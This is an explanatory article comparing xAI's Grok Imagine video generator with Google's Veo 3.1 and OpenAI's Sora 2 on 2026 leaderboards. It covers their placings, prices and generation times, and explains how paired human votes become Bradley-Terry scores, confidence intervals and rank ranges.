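# Grok Imagine 1.0 against Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on the video leaderboards of 2026

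## The three video generators and the claim that Grok Imagine came first

Grok Imagine is the image and video generator of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, which also makes the Grok chatbot. xAI opened the video generator to outside developers in late January 2026. Within days it held first place on public leaderboards that rank video models by votes from people who compare clips without knowing which model made them. Reports at the time compared it with two better-known competitors, Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2.

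The claim that Grok Imagine came first is true of three rankings but not of a fourth. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and runs its own voting site for video, ranked it first in both text-to-video, where a model works from a written prompt alone, and image-to-video, where a model animates a picture. It also led in image-to-video on Arena, a separate voting site called LMArena until early 2026. In Arena's text-to-video ranking, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, the higher-quality version of Sora 2, both placed above it.

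*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports all four placings and puts Grok Imagine fourth in Arena's text-to-video table. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces Arena's tables from February 2026, lists Grok Imagine sixth. Its image-to-video table includes no version of Sora 2, so Grok Imagine ranked first there ahead of Veo 3.1 but was not compared with Sora 2.

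Early coverage reported only part of these results. *xAI's Grok Imagine climbs the leaderboards* (Mink, 2026), a newsletter item of 30 January, reported Grok Imagine's two first places on Artificial Analysis and its position behind Veo and Sora Pro on Arena, but did not separate Arena's two tasks. According to TestingCatalog, a site that covers new AI products, xAI drew attention to its first place in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis. Arena's voters preferred Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro in that same task, so whether Grok Imagine came first in text-to-video depends on the leaderboard.

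### The two tasks and the vote

In text-to-video, the model has to generate the people, setting, light and camera movement as well as the action. Image-to-video starts from a supplied picture, usually with a written prompt that describes what should happen next. *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' rules as of December 2026, treats the picture as the first frame of the clip. Under these rules, a strong model keeps the picture's people, objects and setting consistent while producing the motion, camera work and sound described in the prompt. Since the picture determines much of the clip's look, the task depends less on a model's ability to compose a scene and more on its ability to animate one. A model can do better at one task than at the other, and both sites keep a separate table for each.

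Voting works in much the same way on both sites. Two models receive the same prompt, and in image-to-video the same picture. A voter watches the two clips without seeing the models' names and picks one. On Artificial Analysis's voting page in January 2026, visitors chose the left or the right video and learned which model they had preferred only after voting. People in the field call any site of this kind an arena, with a small "a". A statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a score for each video generator, and the scores determine the ranking.

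### Grok Imagine 1.0

xAI released the generator in two steps, and the version number came with the second. First came the API, the interface through which other companies' software can call the model. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Hits #1 in Video Editing*, a post on a vendor's blog, dates it to 28 January 2026. xAI's own post about it on X, as TestingCatalog reproduced it, carries the date 29 January, a gap that time zones could explain. Version 1.0 followed on 2 February.

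The first-place rankings that Mink reported on 30 January therefore predate the name "1.0". They belong to the API model, which xAI's documentation calls grok-imagine-video and Arena lists as two entries, one for each resolution. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* calls both the API model and the consumer product "Grok Imagine 1.0", which has become their usual name.

Through xAI's chat interfaces, users can make clips of up to 10 seconds at 720p. The API allows up to 15 seconds, at 720p or 480p, and TestingCatalog lists seven aspect ratios, from widescreen to vertical. *Video Overview*, in xAI's developer documentation, gives the same 15-second maximum and lists no resolution above 720p. Veo 3.1 can produce 1080p video, which has 2.25 times as many pixels per frame. Grok Imagine's 720p entry nonetheless ranked just above Veo 3.1's 1080p entry in Arena's image-to-video table.

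The clips come with native sound, meaning the model produces dialogue, sound effects and music along with the picture.

Grok Imagine also edits existing video on written instructions, for example by swapping an object or restyling a scene. For this third task, xAI published its own comparisons on IVEBench, a test of how well a model carries out such edits. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that human raters preferred Grok Imagine to Runway's Aleph 64.1 percent of the time and to Kling O1 57 percent of the time. These figures are sometimes cited with the leaderboard results, but xAI ran the tests itself and did not include Google's or OpenAI's generator.

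xAI disclosed nothing about the technology behind Grok Imagine, so outsiders can compare its output with that of its rivals, but they cannot tell whether a win comes from the model's design, the amount of computing power or the training data.

### Veo 3.1 and Sora 2

Leaderboards rank each version of a model separately, so a claim such as "Grok Imagine beat Sora 2" can be true of one version and false of another. In the February copy of Arena's text-to-video table, Grok Imagine ranks below Sora 2 Pro and above plain Sora 2.

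Google released Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast on 15 October 2025 as a paid preview for developers. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) announced richer native audio for both, from conversation to synchronized sound effects. The Fast version generates video more quickly and cheaply, but at somewhat lower quality. Google updated Veo 3.1 on 13 January 2026, about two weeks before xAI opened its API. The update improved the 1080p output and added 4K, along with vertical video for clips that start from reference images (Fortin, 2026, *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*). A Veo 3.1 clip from November may therefore differ in quality from one made in February, even though the model name is the same.

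Arena's February tables list four Veo 3.1 entries: Veo 3.1 Audio, Veo 3.1 Fast Audio, and a 1080p version of each. "Audio" means the clips have sound, so Veo 3.1 is listed only with sound. Google's older Veo 3 has entries both with and without sound, and the silent ones score far lower.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a social app for sharing the clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described it as a model with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, and introduced Sora 2 Pro as an experimental, higher-quality version for subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan. Both later became available to developers, with clips of up to 12 seconds, according to Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API*. Sora 2 had a maximum resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, while Sora 2 Pro reached 1,792 by 1,024 and took longer to render. OpenAI shut down both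 models on 24 September 2026, according to its developer page *Sora 2*.

### Prices and generation times

Grok Imagine drew much of its attention in January for its price. Launch coverage put a minute of its video at $4.20, against $12 for Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro. Mink and the DeepLearning.AI article *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* both give these figures. Mink mentions sound only for Grok Imagine's price, while the article says all three prices include sound. The companies' own price lists support the Grok Imagine figure but complicate the other two.

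| Model | Price per minute in launch coverage | Developer's list price per minute, 720p with sound | Average time to generate a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | $4.20 | $4.20 | 110.1 seconds |
| Veo 3.1 | $12 | $24 | not reported |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | not reported | $9 | not reported |
| Sora 2 | not reported | $6 | not reported |
| Sora 2 Pro | $30 | $18 | 448.4 seconds |

xAI's price page for developers, *grok-imagine-video*, lists Grok Imagine at $0.07 a second ($4.20 a minute) for 720p video and $0.05 a second for 480p. Image-to-video costs an extra $0.002 for the supplied picture.

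The $12 for Veo 3.1 is almost certainly the price of a minute without sound. The Decoder (2025) reported in September 2025 that Google had cut the price of Veo 3 to $0.40 a second with sound ($24 a minute) and $0.20 without ($12 a minute), and Google kept those prices when it released Veo 3.1 a month later. Google's price list of March 2026 has Veo 3.1 at $0.40 a second with sound, and Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed it at $24 a minute in June 2026. Launch coverage therefore understated Grok Imagine's price advantage over the standard Veo 3.1 by half.

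The error for Sora 2 Pro is in the opposite direction and overstates the price gap. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *Sora 2 Pro*, lists $0.30 a second at 720p and $0.50 at 1,792 by 1,024 pixels. The reported $30 a minute is the price at the larger size, which Grok Imagine cannot produce. At 720p, Grok Imagine's maximum, Sora 2 Pro cost $18 a minute, which reduces the "seven-fold price gap" in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* to a little over four-fold.

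On matched terms, Veo 3.1 was the most expensive of the five and Grok Imagine was still the cheapest. But the launch comparisons also left out the cheaper versions of both rivals. Veo 3.1 Fast, at $9 a minute, cost about twice as much as Grok Imagine, and plain Sora 2, at $6 a minute, cost only about 40 percent more. Veo 3.1 Fast is the more important omission because it also ranked above Grok Imagine in text-to-video on Arena.

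Artificial Analysis timed the models itself and found that Grok Imagine took 110.1 seconds on average to deliver a clip, about a quarter of Sora 2 Pro's 448.4 seconds. MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 took 167.1 seconds. Two other Chinese models, Kling 2.5 Turbo (89.2 seconds) and Vidu Q2 (39.1 seconds), were faster than Grok Imagine. By these measurements Grok Imagine was not the fastest, although xAI's post on X had advertised "the world's fastest, and most powerful video API".

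The comparison with Sora 2 Pro may also mix resolutions. Artificial Analysis' *Sora 2 Pro Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* describes the method as of June 2026. The company requested a five-second clip once a day, at 1080p or the closest setting the model offered, and took the median time over 14 days, including the time to download the finished file. If the same rule applied in January, Grok Imagine was rendering at 720p while Sora 2 Pro rendered frames with twice as many pixels, and some of the four-fold difference in speed reflects the larger picture. The higher resolution would also explain the $30 price, since Artificial Analysis takes its prices at the same settings as its timings. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives no generation time for Veo 3.1, the rival Grok Imagine beat most narrowly, so it doesn't show whether Grok Imagine was faster.

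## How paired votes become a score and a rank

Each vote records which two models made the clips and which clip the voter preferred. It doesn't score either clip or record how much better the winner was. Some pairs of models are also compared far more often than others, so a plain win percentage would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents.

Arena and Artificial Analysis both use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the result of any pairing from the two strengths. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952.

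### The formula and the Elo scale

If two models have strengths a and b, both positive numbers, the probability that a voter prefers the model with strength a is

P = a / (a + b)

A model with strength 3 should therefore win three votes out of four against a model with strength 1. Leaderboards convert these strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings. With A and B now standing for the two scores, the same formula becomes

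P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *CoArena* (2026), a paper on ranking AI agents by human votes, calculates a score as 1,000 plus about 173.72 times the natural logarithm of the strength. Arena's published code used the same scale of 400 and base of 10, according to the blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024). LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic" because it doesn't change any predictions.

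| Lead in points | Expected win rate of the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 23 | 53.3% |
| 52 | 57.4% |
| 133 | 68.3% |

Scores in the thousands make small leads look more important than they are. A model that leads by 5 points should win about 507 of 1,000 votes against its rival. Even with a 52-point lead, voters should prefer the lower-scoring model's clip more than four times in ten.

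### A worked example with three models

Suppose three video generators, A, B and C, meet each other 100 times per pair, with these invented results:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 60 | 115 |
| B | 45 | – | 60 | 105 |
| C | 40 | 40 | – | 80 |

No set of strengths reproduces this table exactly. If A beats B 55 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C about 65 percent of the time, but A actually won 60 percent. Maximum likelihood estimation therefore finds the strengths that make the full set of votes most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the strengths at which each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total.

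The computer can start all three models at 1,000 points, which predicts 100 wins for each. A won 15 more than predicted, B won 5 more and C won 20 fewer, so the computer raises A and B and lowers C. The first correction gives scores of 1,035, 1,012 and 954. The second lowers C to 953, and after that the scores, rounded to the nearest point, no longer change.

These scores predict that A wins 53.4 votes in 100 against B and 61.6 against C, which adds up to its actual total of 115. The prediction against B is lower than the 55 votes A won because A did no better against C than B did, which suggests that A and B are closer than their direct votes indicate. A model's score therefore also depends on votes between other models.

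Some voting sites allow ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side, which pulls the two scores together. Ameli and colleagues found this too crude for chatbot votes, where ties are common. Two older models designed for ties also fitted them poorly, with errors above 10 percent. A more flexible version, which lets the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair, cut those errors by a factor of about 100.

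### Why scores from different leaderboards cannot be compared

Adding 100 points to every model in the example would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. The votes cannot determine where the scale starts, so each site picks a starting point. The scores above put the average of the three models at 1,000. Fixing C at 1,000 instead would give A 1,082 and B 1,059 from the same votes.

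Leaderboards fix their scales at different points. Under its rules of late 2026, Artificial Analysis sets Kling 3.0 at 1,000 in its text-to-video rankings, and it scores clips with sound separately from silent ones. Arena's chatbot ranking, Chatbot Arena, set Mixtral, an older language model, at 1,114. Readers therefore can't tell which of two models is better by comparing a score of 1,400 on one site with 1,250 on another.

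Comparing leads across sites is risky too. A 50-point lead means a 57 percent win rate among one site's voters, on that site's prompts. Different voters and prompts could change the gap between the same two models or reverse their order.

### Why the sites fit all votes at once

Chess ratings use the same win-probability formula but update after every game. A player's new rating is the old one plus K times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected result. The constant K sets how far a single game can move a rating.

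Elo scores depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and A wins one vote and then loses one. The win takes A to 1,016 and B to 984. A's expected win rate is now 54.6 percent, so it loses more points on the second vote than it gained on the first, and it finishes at 998.5 against B's 1,001.5. If A loses first and wins second, it finishes ahead by the same three points. A Bradley-Terry fit ignores the order and gives both models the same score.

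Chess federations give recent games more weight because players improve and decline. Arena first used the chess method but found that the ratings varied too much. It tried different values of K, then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, and in December 2023 it switched to Bradley-Terry. Arena explained that it had the full history of votes and that most models stay the same after release, though it acknowledged that companies can change a hosted model without notice. Google updated Veo 3.1 in January 2026. If votes from before and after that update enter the same fit, the score reflects a mixture of the two versions.

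### Confidence intervals and the gap between two scores

A score comes from a limited number of votes, so another batch would give a slightly different score. Leaderboards express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, usually at the 95 percent level. If a site repeated the whole vote many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true score, meaning the score that unlimited votes of the same kind would produce.

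More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes four times as many. For two evenly matched models that meet only each other, *CoArena* puts the uncertainty in their score gap at about 681 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 68 points either way after 100 votes and about 22 after 1,000. By the same formula, two models 23 points apart need about 880 direct votes before the interval around their gap excludes zero. A gap of 5 points needs about 18,600, and a gap of 1 point needs more than 460,000. On a real leaderboard, votes against other models provide some of that evidence.

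In the worked example the three scores and their intervals are:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,035 ± 33 | 1,003 to 1,068 |
| B | 1,012 ± 32 | 979 to 1,044 |
| C | 953 ± 33 | 920 to 986 |

Judging whether one model is really ahead of another requires the interval around the gap between their scores. A common approximation is to square the two ± figures, add them and take the square root. For A and B this gives √(33² + 32²), or about 46 points, while the full calculation gives 56. The approximation is too low here because it treats the errors in the two scores as independent. With only three models scored around a common average, an error that raises one score lowers the others. This effect is small in a table of dozens of models that have all been compared often, so the approximation works well there.

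A's lead over B is therefore 23 points, plus or minus 56. A's true win rate against B could be from about 45 to 61 percent, so these votes cannot establish either that one model is better or that the two are equal.

One model can be measurably ahead of another even when their intervals overlap. The intervals of B and C overlap between 979 and 986, but the gap between the models is 59 points, give or take 56. That range narrowly excludes zero, so B is ahead of C at the 95 percent level. Readers often treat any overlap as a tie, but calling B and C tied assumes that B's score is far too high and C's far too low at the same time, which is much less likely than either error alone. Two models with intervals of ±9 overlap until they are 18 points apart, but a gap of about 13 points is enough to separate them.

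Two models' score intervals can overlap even when the gap between their scores exceeds its margin of error. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind Arena's leaderboards, includes a sample table of chatbots in which OpenAI's o3 scores 1,079.4 (interval 1,072.9 to 1,085.9) and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 1,067.2 (1,059.4 to 1,075.0). The intervals overlap by about two points, but the gap is 12.2 points, give or take roughly 10.2 if the two errors are treated as independent.

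### From intervals to a rank spread

Arena also shows a rank spread beside each model, which its help pages describe as the range of possible ranks based on confidence intervals (Arena, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for deriving such a range. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose entire interval lies below its own.

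In the example, no interval lies entirely above A's, and only C's lies entirely below it, so A's spread is 1 to 2. B's interval overlaps both of the others, so its spread is 1 to 3, and C's is 2 to 3. B's spread includes third place even though the votes separate it from C, because the rule uses the same overlap test and is equally conservative. Chiang and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, the rule needs wider intervals than usual, because every interval in the table has to be correct at the same time.

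A rank range can also come from simulation. The computer draws a random score for each model from the range its votes allow, ranks the models, and repeats the process many times. *CoArena* demonstrates the method with five invented agents and 211 votes. The leader's interval overlapped the runner-up's by 38 points, yet the leader came first in 97.3 percent of 2,000 draws. Artificial Analysis adopted simulation for its overall text-to-video ranking in the rules it used in late 2026.

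Ranges of this kind are least reliable when models are truly equal. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested rank ranges on artificial data with known true ranks. One method was the bootstrap, which recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the data. Its ranges contained the true ranks about 98 percent of the time when no models were tied, but only 66 percent of the time when some were. When two models tie for first, a correct range for each has to include both first and second place, and the bootstrap often left one out. Ranges built by testing every pair of models directly were right about 98 percent of the time even with ties. Bootstrap ranges therefore call for caution at the top of a close leaderboard, where near-ties are most likely.

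### Reweighting and votes that are not independent

Voting sites don't show every pair of models equally often. New models have had less time to receive votes, and retired ones no longer receive any. Chatbot Arena also favoured pairs where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most.

One number per model can't capture everything about voters' preferences, so the scores depend partly on how often the site shows each pairing. A model may do unusually well against one rival, and if the site shows that pairing very often, it has too much influence on the score. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a correction on 23 July 2025 that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears. If one pairing has 900 votes and another has 100, each vote in the rarer pairing counts nine times as much, so both pairings have the same total weight.

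The change also widens the interval, because a few votes now carry much of the weight. In the simple case of averaging those two pairings equally, the 1,000 votes are only as informative as 360 equally weighted votes, and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide. Arena reported wider intervals after the change and expected more ties in its rankings, especially where models had few votes.

On the same day, Arena announced a faster way to calculate the intervals. It had been using the bootstrap, which is slow when there are many votes, and replaced it with a closed-form method, which computes each interval directly from an equation. Arena found that the two methods gave nearly identical intervals, so the reweighting accounts for the extra width.

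The usual calculation also assumes that votes are independent, and they often aren't. One person may cast hundreds of votes and always prefer vivid colours. Several people may judge the same pair of clips, as Arena's video leaderboards allowed when they opened in August 2025. If one of the clips has an obvious glitch, five voters will probably all reject it, and the leaderboard counts five results, though together they provide little more evidence than one. If every pair had five voters who always agreed, the true interval would be more than twice as wide as the calculated one.

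Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its late-2026 rules that its intervals treat each vote as independent and "may be slightly narrow" if votes from the same evaluator or prompt are correlated. *CoArena* corrects for this correlation by grouping each judge's votes before calculating the interval. The method gives no interval when there are too few judges, as would have happened if three people had cast all 211 votes in the paper's example.

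### How stable the rankings are

Different rating methods can produce different rankings from the same votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods on two sets of chatbot votes. The set from Chatbot Arena had 244,978 comparisons spread very unevenly across 57 models, and the other was a controlled set of 2,858 comparisons in which 11 models appeared about equally often. The methods were chess-style Elo; Bradley-Terry; Glicko, a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is; and a Markov chain method, which simulates walkers who tend to move from losing models to winning ones.

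The first test took groups of three models in which voters preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether each method's final ranking kept this order. On the Chatbot Arena votes, Bradley-Terry kept it in 77 percent of cases, Elo in 68, Glicko in 57 and the Markov chain in 51. The second test measured how well each method predicted held-out votes, using an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. Elo scored 0.90, Glicko 0.88, Bradley-Terry 0.82 and the Markov chain 0.77. On the controlled set, all four scored 0.87 or 0.88.

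Daynauth and colleagues still advised against Elo, because its rankings depended heavily on the choice of K and stayed unstable even after 1,000 reshufflings of the votes. They recommended Bradley-Terry for evenly spread votes and Glicko for large, uneven sets. The case for Glicko rests more on its predictions than on its ordering, since it did poorly in the first test.

The researchers' concern about uneven votes applies to newly released video generators. A model that wins most of its first few comparisons can get a very high Bradley-Terry score on little evidence. Michigan Engineering's summary of the study, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, warns that a newer model may look stronger than it should. Weighting the votes made little difference when the researchers tried it. The width of the score's interval is the better guide because it shows how little evidence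 there is, even when the score is high.

First place can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker chatbot, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because the fitted ranking model had predicted an easy win.

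This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues picked the two most damaging votes, and losing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The two versions of GPT-4 were also very close to begin with, and the researchers found that smaller gaps are easier to reverse. But removing a small share of votes also changed the leader on other leaderboards, none of them for video generation. It took 28 of 29,845 votes in a ranking of models that answer questions about images, and 18 of 10,501 in a ranking for web design. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was the most robust, with 92 of 3,355 votes needed to change the leader. The researchers thought its robustness was probably due to the expert judges and the choice of questions.

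## First place on Artificial Analysis, and what changed when sound counted

Mink reported that Grok Imagine led both of Artificial Analysis' video rankings within about two days of the API opening. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists Runway's Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1 among the models that ranked below it. Andrew Ng has disclosed an investment in Artificial Analysis, which gives him a stake in the leaderboard's reputation but not in which model leads it. Artificial Analysis says it takes no payment from providers for listings or favourable results.

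Neither report gives scores, confidence intervals, vote counts or the ranks of Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2 Pro, and no dated copy of the January tables has been found. Grok Imagine's lead could therefore have been 1 point or 40. Two other video companies have each claimed the place below it. ShengShu Technology (2026) announced on 30 January that its Vidu Q3 ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis, and PixVerse has claimed second place in both tasks for its V5.6.

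Grok Imagine's first place two days after launch may also have rested on few votes. By 24 February it had 4,454 votes in the ranking for clips with sound, or about 165 a day since the API opened. Two days at that pace would give an interval of about ±37 points. But Artificial Analysis could have started collecting votes before the launch. Its February table included an unreleased model, code-named "up-high", with 2,219 votes.

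### How the January vote worked

Voters in January probably watched the clips without sound. The best evidence is that Grok Imagine beat Kling 2.5 Turbo and Gen-4.5, neither of which appears in Artificial Analysis' June table of models with sound. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* also gives Kling 2.5 Turbo's price as a price without audio. A ranking that included both models must have accepted silent clips. An undated AIgazine article, *Lightricks LTX2 tops open video model rankings with 1198 Elo score*, supports this too, because it lists LTX-2 Pro, which can generate sound, as "LTX-2 Pro (No Audio)".

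On 17 January, Artificial Analysis's voting page had keyboard shortcuts for choosing, pausing and restarting a video, but none for volume. This is weaker evidence, because the video player could have had its own sound button. Together, these details suggest that Grok Imagine won its first places on picture and motion, and that its dialogue, effects and music did not count.

The voting page also had no box for typing a prompt, so the site must have supplied the prompts. Artificial Analysis had done the same in its earlier ranking of image generators. *Image Generators in the Arena* says the company picked two models at random, gave both the same prompt and let the general public judge the results. It is unknown how many video prompts the company used in January 2026 or who wrote them.

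It is harder to establish whose votes counted. Anyone could vote on the January page, and Artificial Analysis still attributed its scores to users in June, on pages such as *Vidu Q2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*, and in August. But by October, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, its page for image-to-video with sound, said that votes on clips with sound come only from "validated private evaluators". The silent image-to-video scores also include public votes, but only those cast before 1 January 2026.

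Grok Imagine's API opened four weeks after that cut-off, so under the October rule no public vote on its clips would count. It's still unclear whether public votes counted in January. Artificial Analysis may have switched to private evaluators at New Year and left the old wording on its pages, or it may have counted public votes for months and removed them later.

The vote totals fit a later removal better. In image-to-video with sound, Veo 3.1 Fast's total fell from 14,162 votes in August to 5,042 in October, and Kling 3.0 Pro's fell from 14,773 to 5,211. But a new version of a benchmark can also drop votes on old prompts or on models that have left the list, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether the public put Grok Imagine first.

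### The first dated scores

The earliest dated scores come from *SkyReels-V4* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a video generator from a rival company, Skywork AI. The paper reproduces Artificial Analysis' text-to-video table for clips with sound as it stood on 24 February. Skywork's model is the "up-high" entry in third place.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kling 3.0 Pro | 1,094 ± 11 | 3,793 |
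| 2 | Kling 3.0 Standard | 1,092 ± 11 | 3,692 |
| 3 | SkyReels V4 ("up-high") | 1,089 ± 14 | 2,219 |
| 4 | Veo 3.1 | 1,084 ± 11 | 3,721 |
| 5 | Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,083 ± 12 | 3,028 |
| 6 | Vidu Q3 Pro | 1,081 ± 10 | 4,550 |
| 7 | Grok Imagine | 1,079 ± 10 | 4,454 |
| 8 | Sora 2 (December) | 1,077 ± 12 | 3,150 |
| 9 | Sora 2 Pro | 1,064 ± 12 | 3,079 |
| 10 | Wan 2.6 | 1,031 ± 12 | 3,195 |

Less than four weeks after its first places, Grok Imagine ranked seventh when sound was included. The top nine models were so close that their order means little. Only 30 points separated Kling 3.0 Pro in first from Sora 2 Pro in ninth, so voters should have preferred Kling about 54 times in 100. Grok Imagine was 5 points behind Veo 3.1 and 15 ahead of Sora 2 Pro, but both gaps were within their margins of error, which were about 15 and nearly 16 points. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed for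 rank spreads, Grok Imagine could have held any place from first to ninth, and it was clearly ahead only of Wan 2.6.

New competitors account for only part of the drop. Kling 3.0 came out in February and SkyReels V4 was still unreleased, but without their three entries Grok Imagine would still have been fourth, behind Vidu Q3 Pro and both versions of Veo 3.1.

### June 2026: fourth without sound, eleventh with it

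By 16 June Artificial Analysis had more votes and slightly narrower intervals. It ranked Grok Imagine 11th in text-to-video with sound, at 1,078 ± 9 from 6,600 votes. Two newer models, ByteDance's Dreamina Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, shared the lead at 1,211. The versions of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 were all close to Grok Imagine.

| Rank | Model | Score with sound | Grok Imagine's lead | Margin of error on the lead |
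|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Veo 3.1 | 1,094 ± 9 | −16 | ±13 |
| 6 | Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,089 ± 9 | −11 | ±13 |
| 9 | Sora 2 (December) | 1,080 ± 9 | −2 | ±13 |
| 12 | Veo 3.1 Lite | 1,075 ± 10 | +3 | ±13 |
| 13 | Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 ± 9 | +6 | ±13 |

Only the standard Veo 3.1 was ahead of Grok Imagine by more than the margin of error. Even that result is borderline, because comparing Grok Imagine with five rivals raises the odds that at least one gap that large will appear by chance. A cautious correction for this widens the margin to about 17 points, just above Veo 3.1's 16-point lead. The lead is also small in practice, since voters should prefer Veo 3.1 in only about 52 of 100 comparisons. The gaps between Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 Fast or either version of Sora 2 were within the margin of error.

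Artificial Analysis gave Grok Imagine a range of 8th to 13th place, which seems narrower than the votes justify. The published ranges match those produced by moving one model's score to each end of its interval and treating every other score as exact. Chiang and colleagues' rule, which lets the other scores vary too, gives Grok Imagine a range of 4th to 14th.

In the silent text-to-video ranking of the same date, Grok Imagine was fourth at 1,233. HappyHorse-1.0 led with 1,357, followed by Seedance 2.0 at 1,273 and Kling 3.0 Pro at 1,250. Kling 3.0 Omni Pro was one point behind Grok Imagine. Artificial Analysis listed these five scores without intervals in the summary below its table. If they were about as precise as the scores with sound, Grok Imagine was clearly behind the top three and level with Kling 3.0 Omni Pro.

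Grok Imagine's silent score barely changed that spring. Reka, an AI company that republishes leaderboard scores on its website, listed the model sixth at 1,231 in about May. By June it had gained only two points but climbed two places, partly because SkyReels V4, fourth in Reka's list at 1,239, was no longer in the top five.

### Whether sound explains the difference

Grok Imagine's scores of 1,233 without sound and 1,078 with it are on different scales, so the 155-point difference does not measure a loss. In June Artificial Analysis set the scale for clips with sound by fixing ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro at 1,000. Grok Imagine's lead over the same rival can be compared across the two rankings. Seven other models have published scores in both for 16 June.

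| Rival | Grok Imagine's lead without sound | Grok Imagine's lead with sound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | −40 | −133 | −93 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | +1 | −21 | −22 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | −124 | −133 | −9 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | +108 | +102 | −6 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | −17 | −15 | +2 |
| LTX-2 Fast | +103 | +149 | +46 |
| LTX-2 Pro | +99 | +174 | +75 |

Each change combines the errors in four scores, so if the silent scores were as precise as the others, a change would need to exceed about 18 points to count as a real difference. By that standard, Grok Imagine did about as well with sound as without it against Kling 3.0 Pro, HappyHorse-1.0 and LTX-2.3 Fast. It did much worse against Seedance 2.0 and somewhat worse against Kling 3.0 Omni Pro, but much better against the two LTX-2 models from Lightricks. Its sound was therefore not poor by the standards of the field, though some of its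 closest rivals gained more from theirs.

Google's and OpenAI's models seem to be among those that gained when sound counted. Veo 3.1 was not in the silent top five, so if it was still in that ranking, it scored no higher than Grok Imagine. With sound, it led Grok Imagine by 16 points, a relative gain of at least 16 points and possibly far more.

The evidence for Sora 2 is less direct but shows a larger change. Magic Hour (2026), a website that collects scores from several leaderboards, listed Sora 2 Pro in 19th place on Artificial Analysis at 1,196 on 6 April, and the December version of Sora 2 in 24th at 1,176. These appear to be silent scores, because the same list includes Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo. Reka's figure for Grok Imagine, from about a month later, is about 35 points above Sora 2 Pro's score and 55 above Sora 2's. With sound, Grok Imagine led Sora 2 Pro by only 6 points and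 trailed Sora 2 by 2. The dates differ, so the size of the change is approximate, but voters apparently liked Sora 2 much better when they could hear it.

PixVerse V5.6 had the opposite result. Magic Hour's April page listed it seventh on Artificial Analysis's ranking without sound, at 1,228, about level with Grok Imagine. In the June ranking with sound, it was 20th at 947, 131 points behind Grok Imagine. With that gap, voters would be expected to prefer Grok Imagine's clips 68 percent of the time.

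The ranks make the effect on Grok Imagine look larger than it was. In the June table with sound, the 11 models from third to 13th place were within 27 points of each other, so a modest change in preferences could move a model many places. Grok Imagine was only 21 points below third place.

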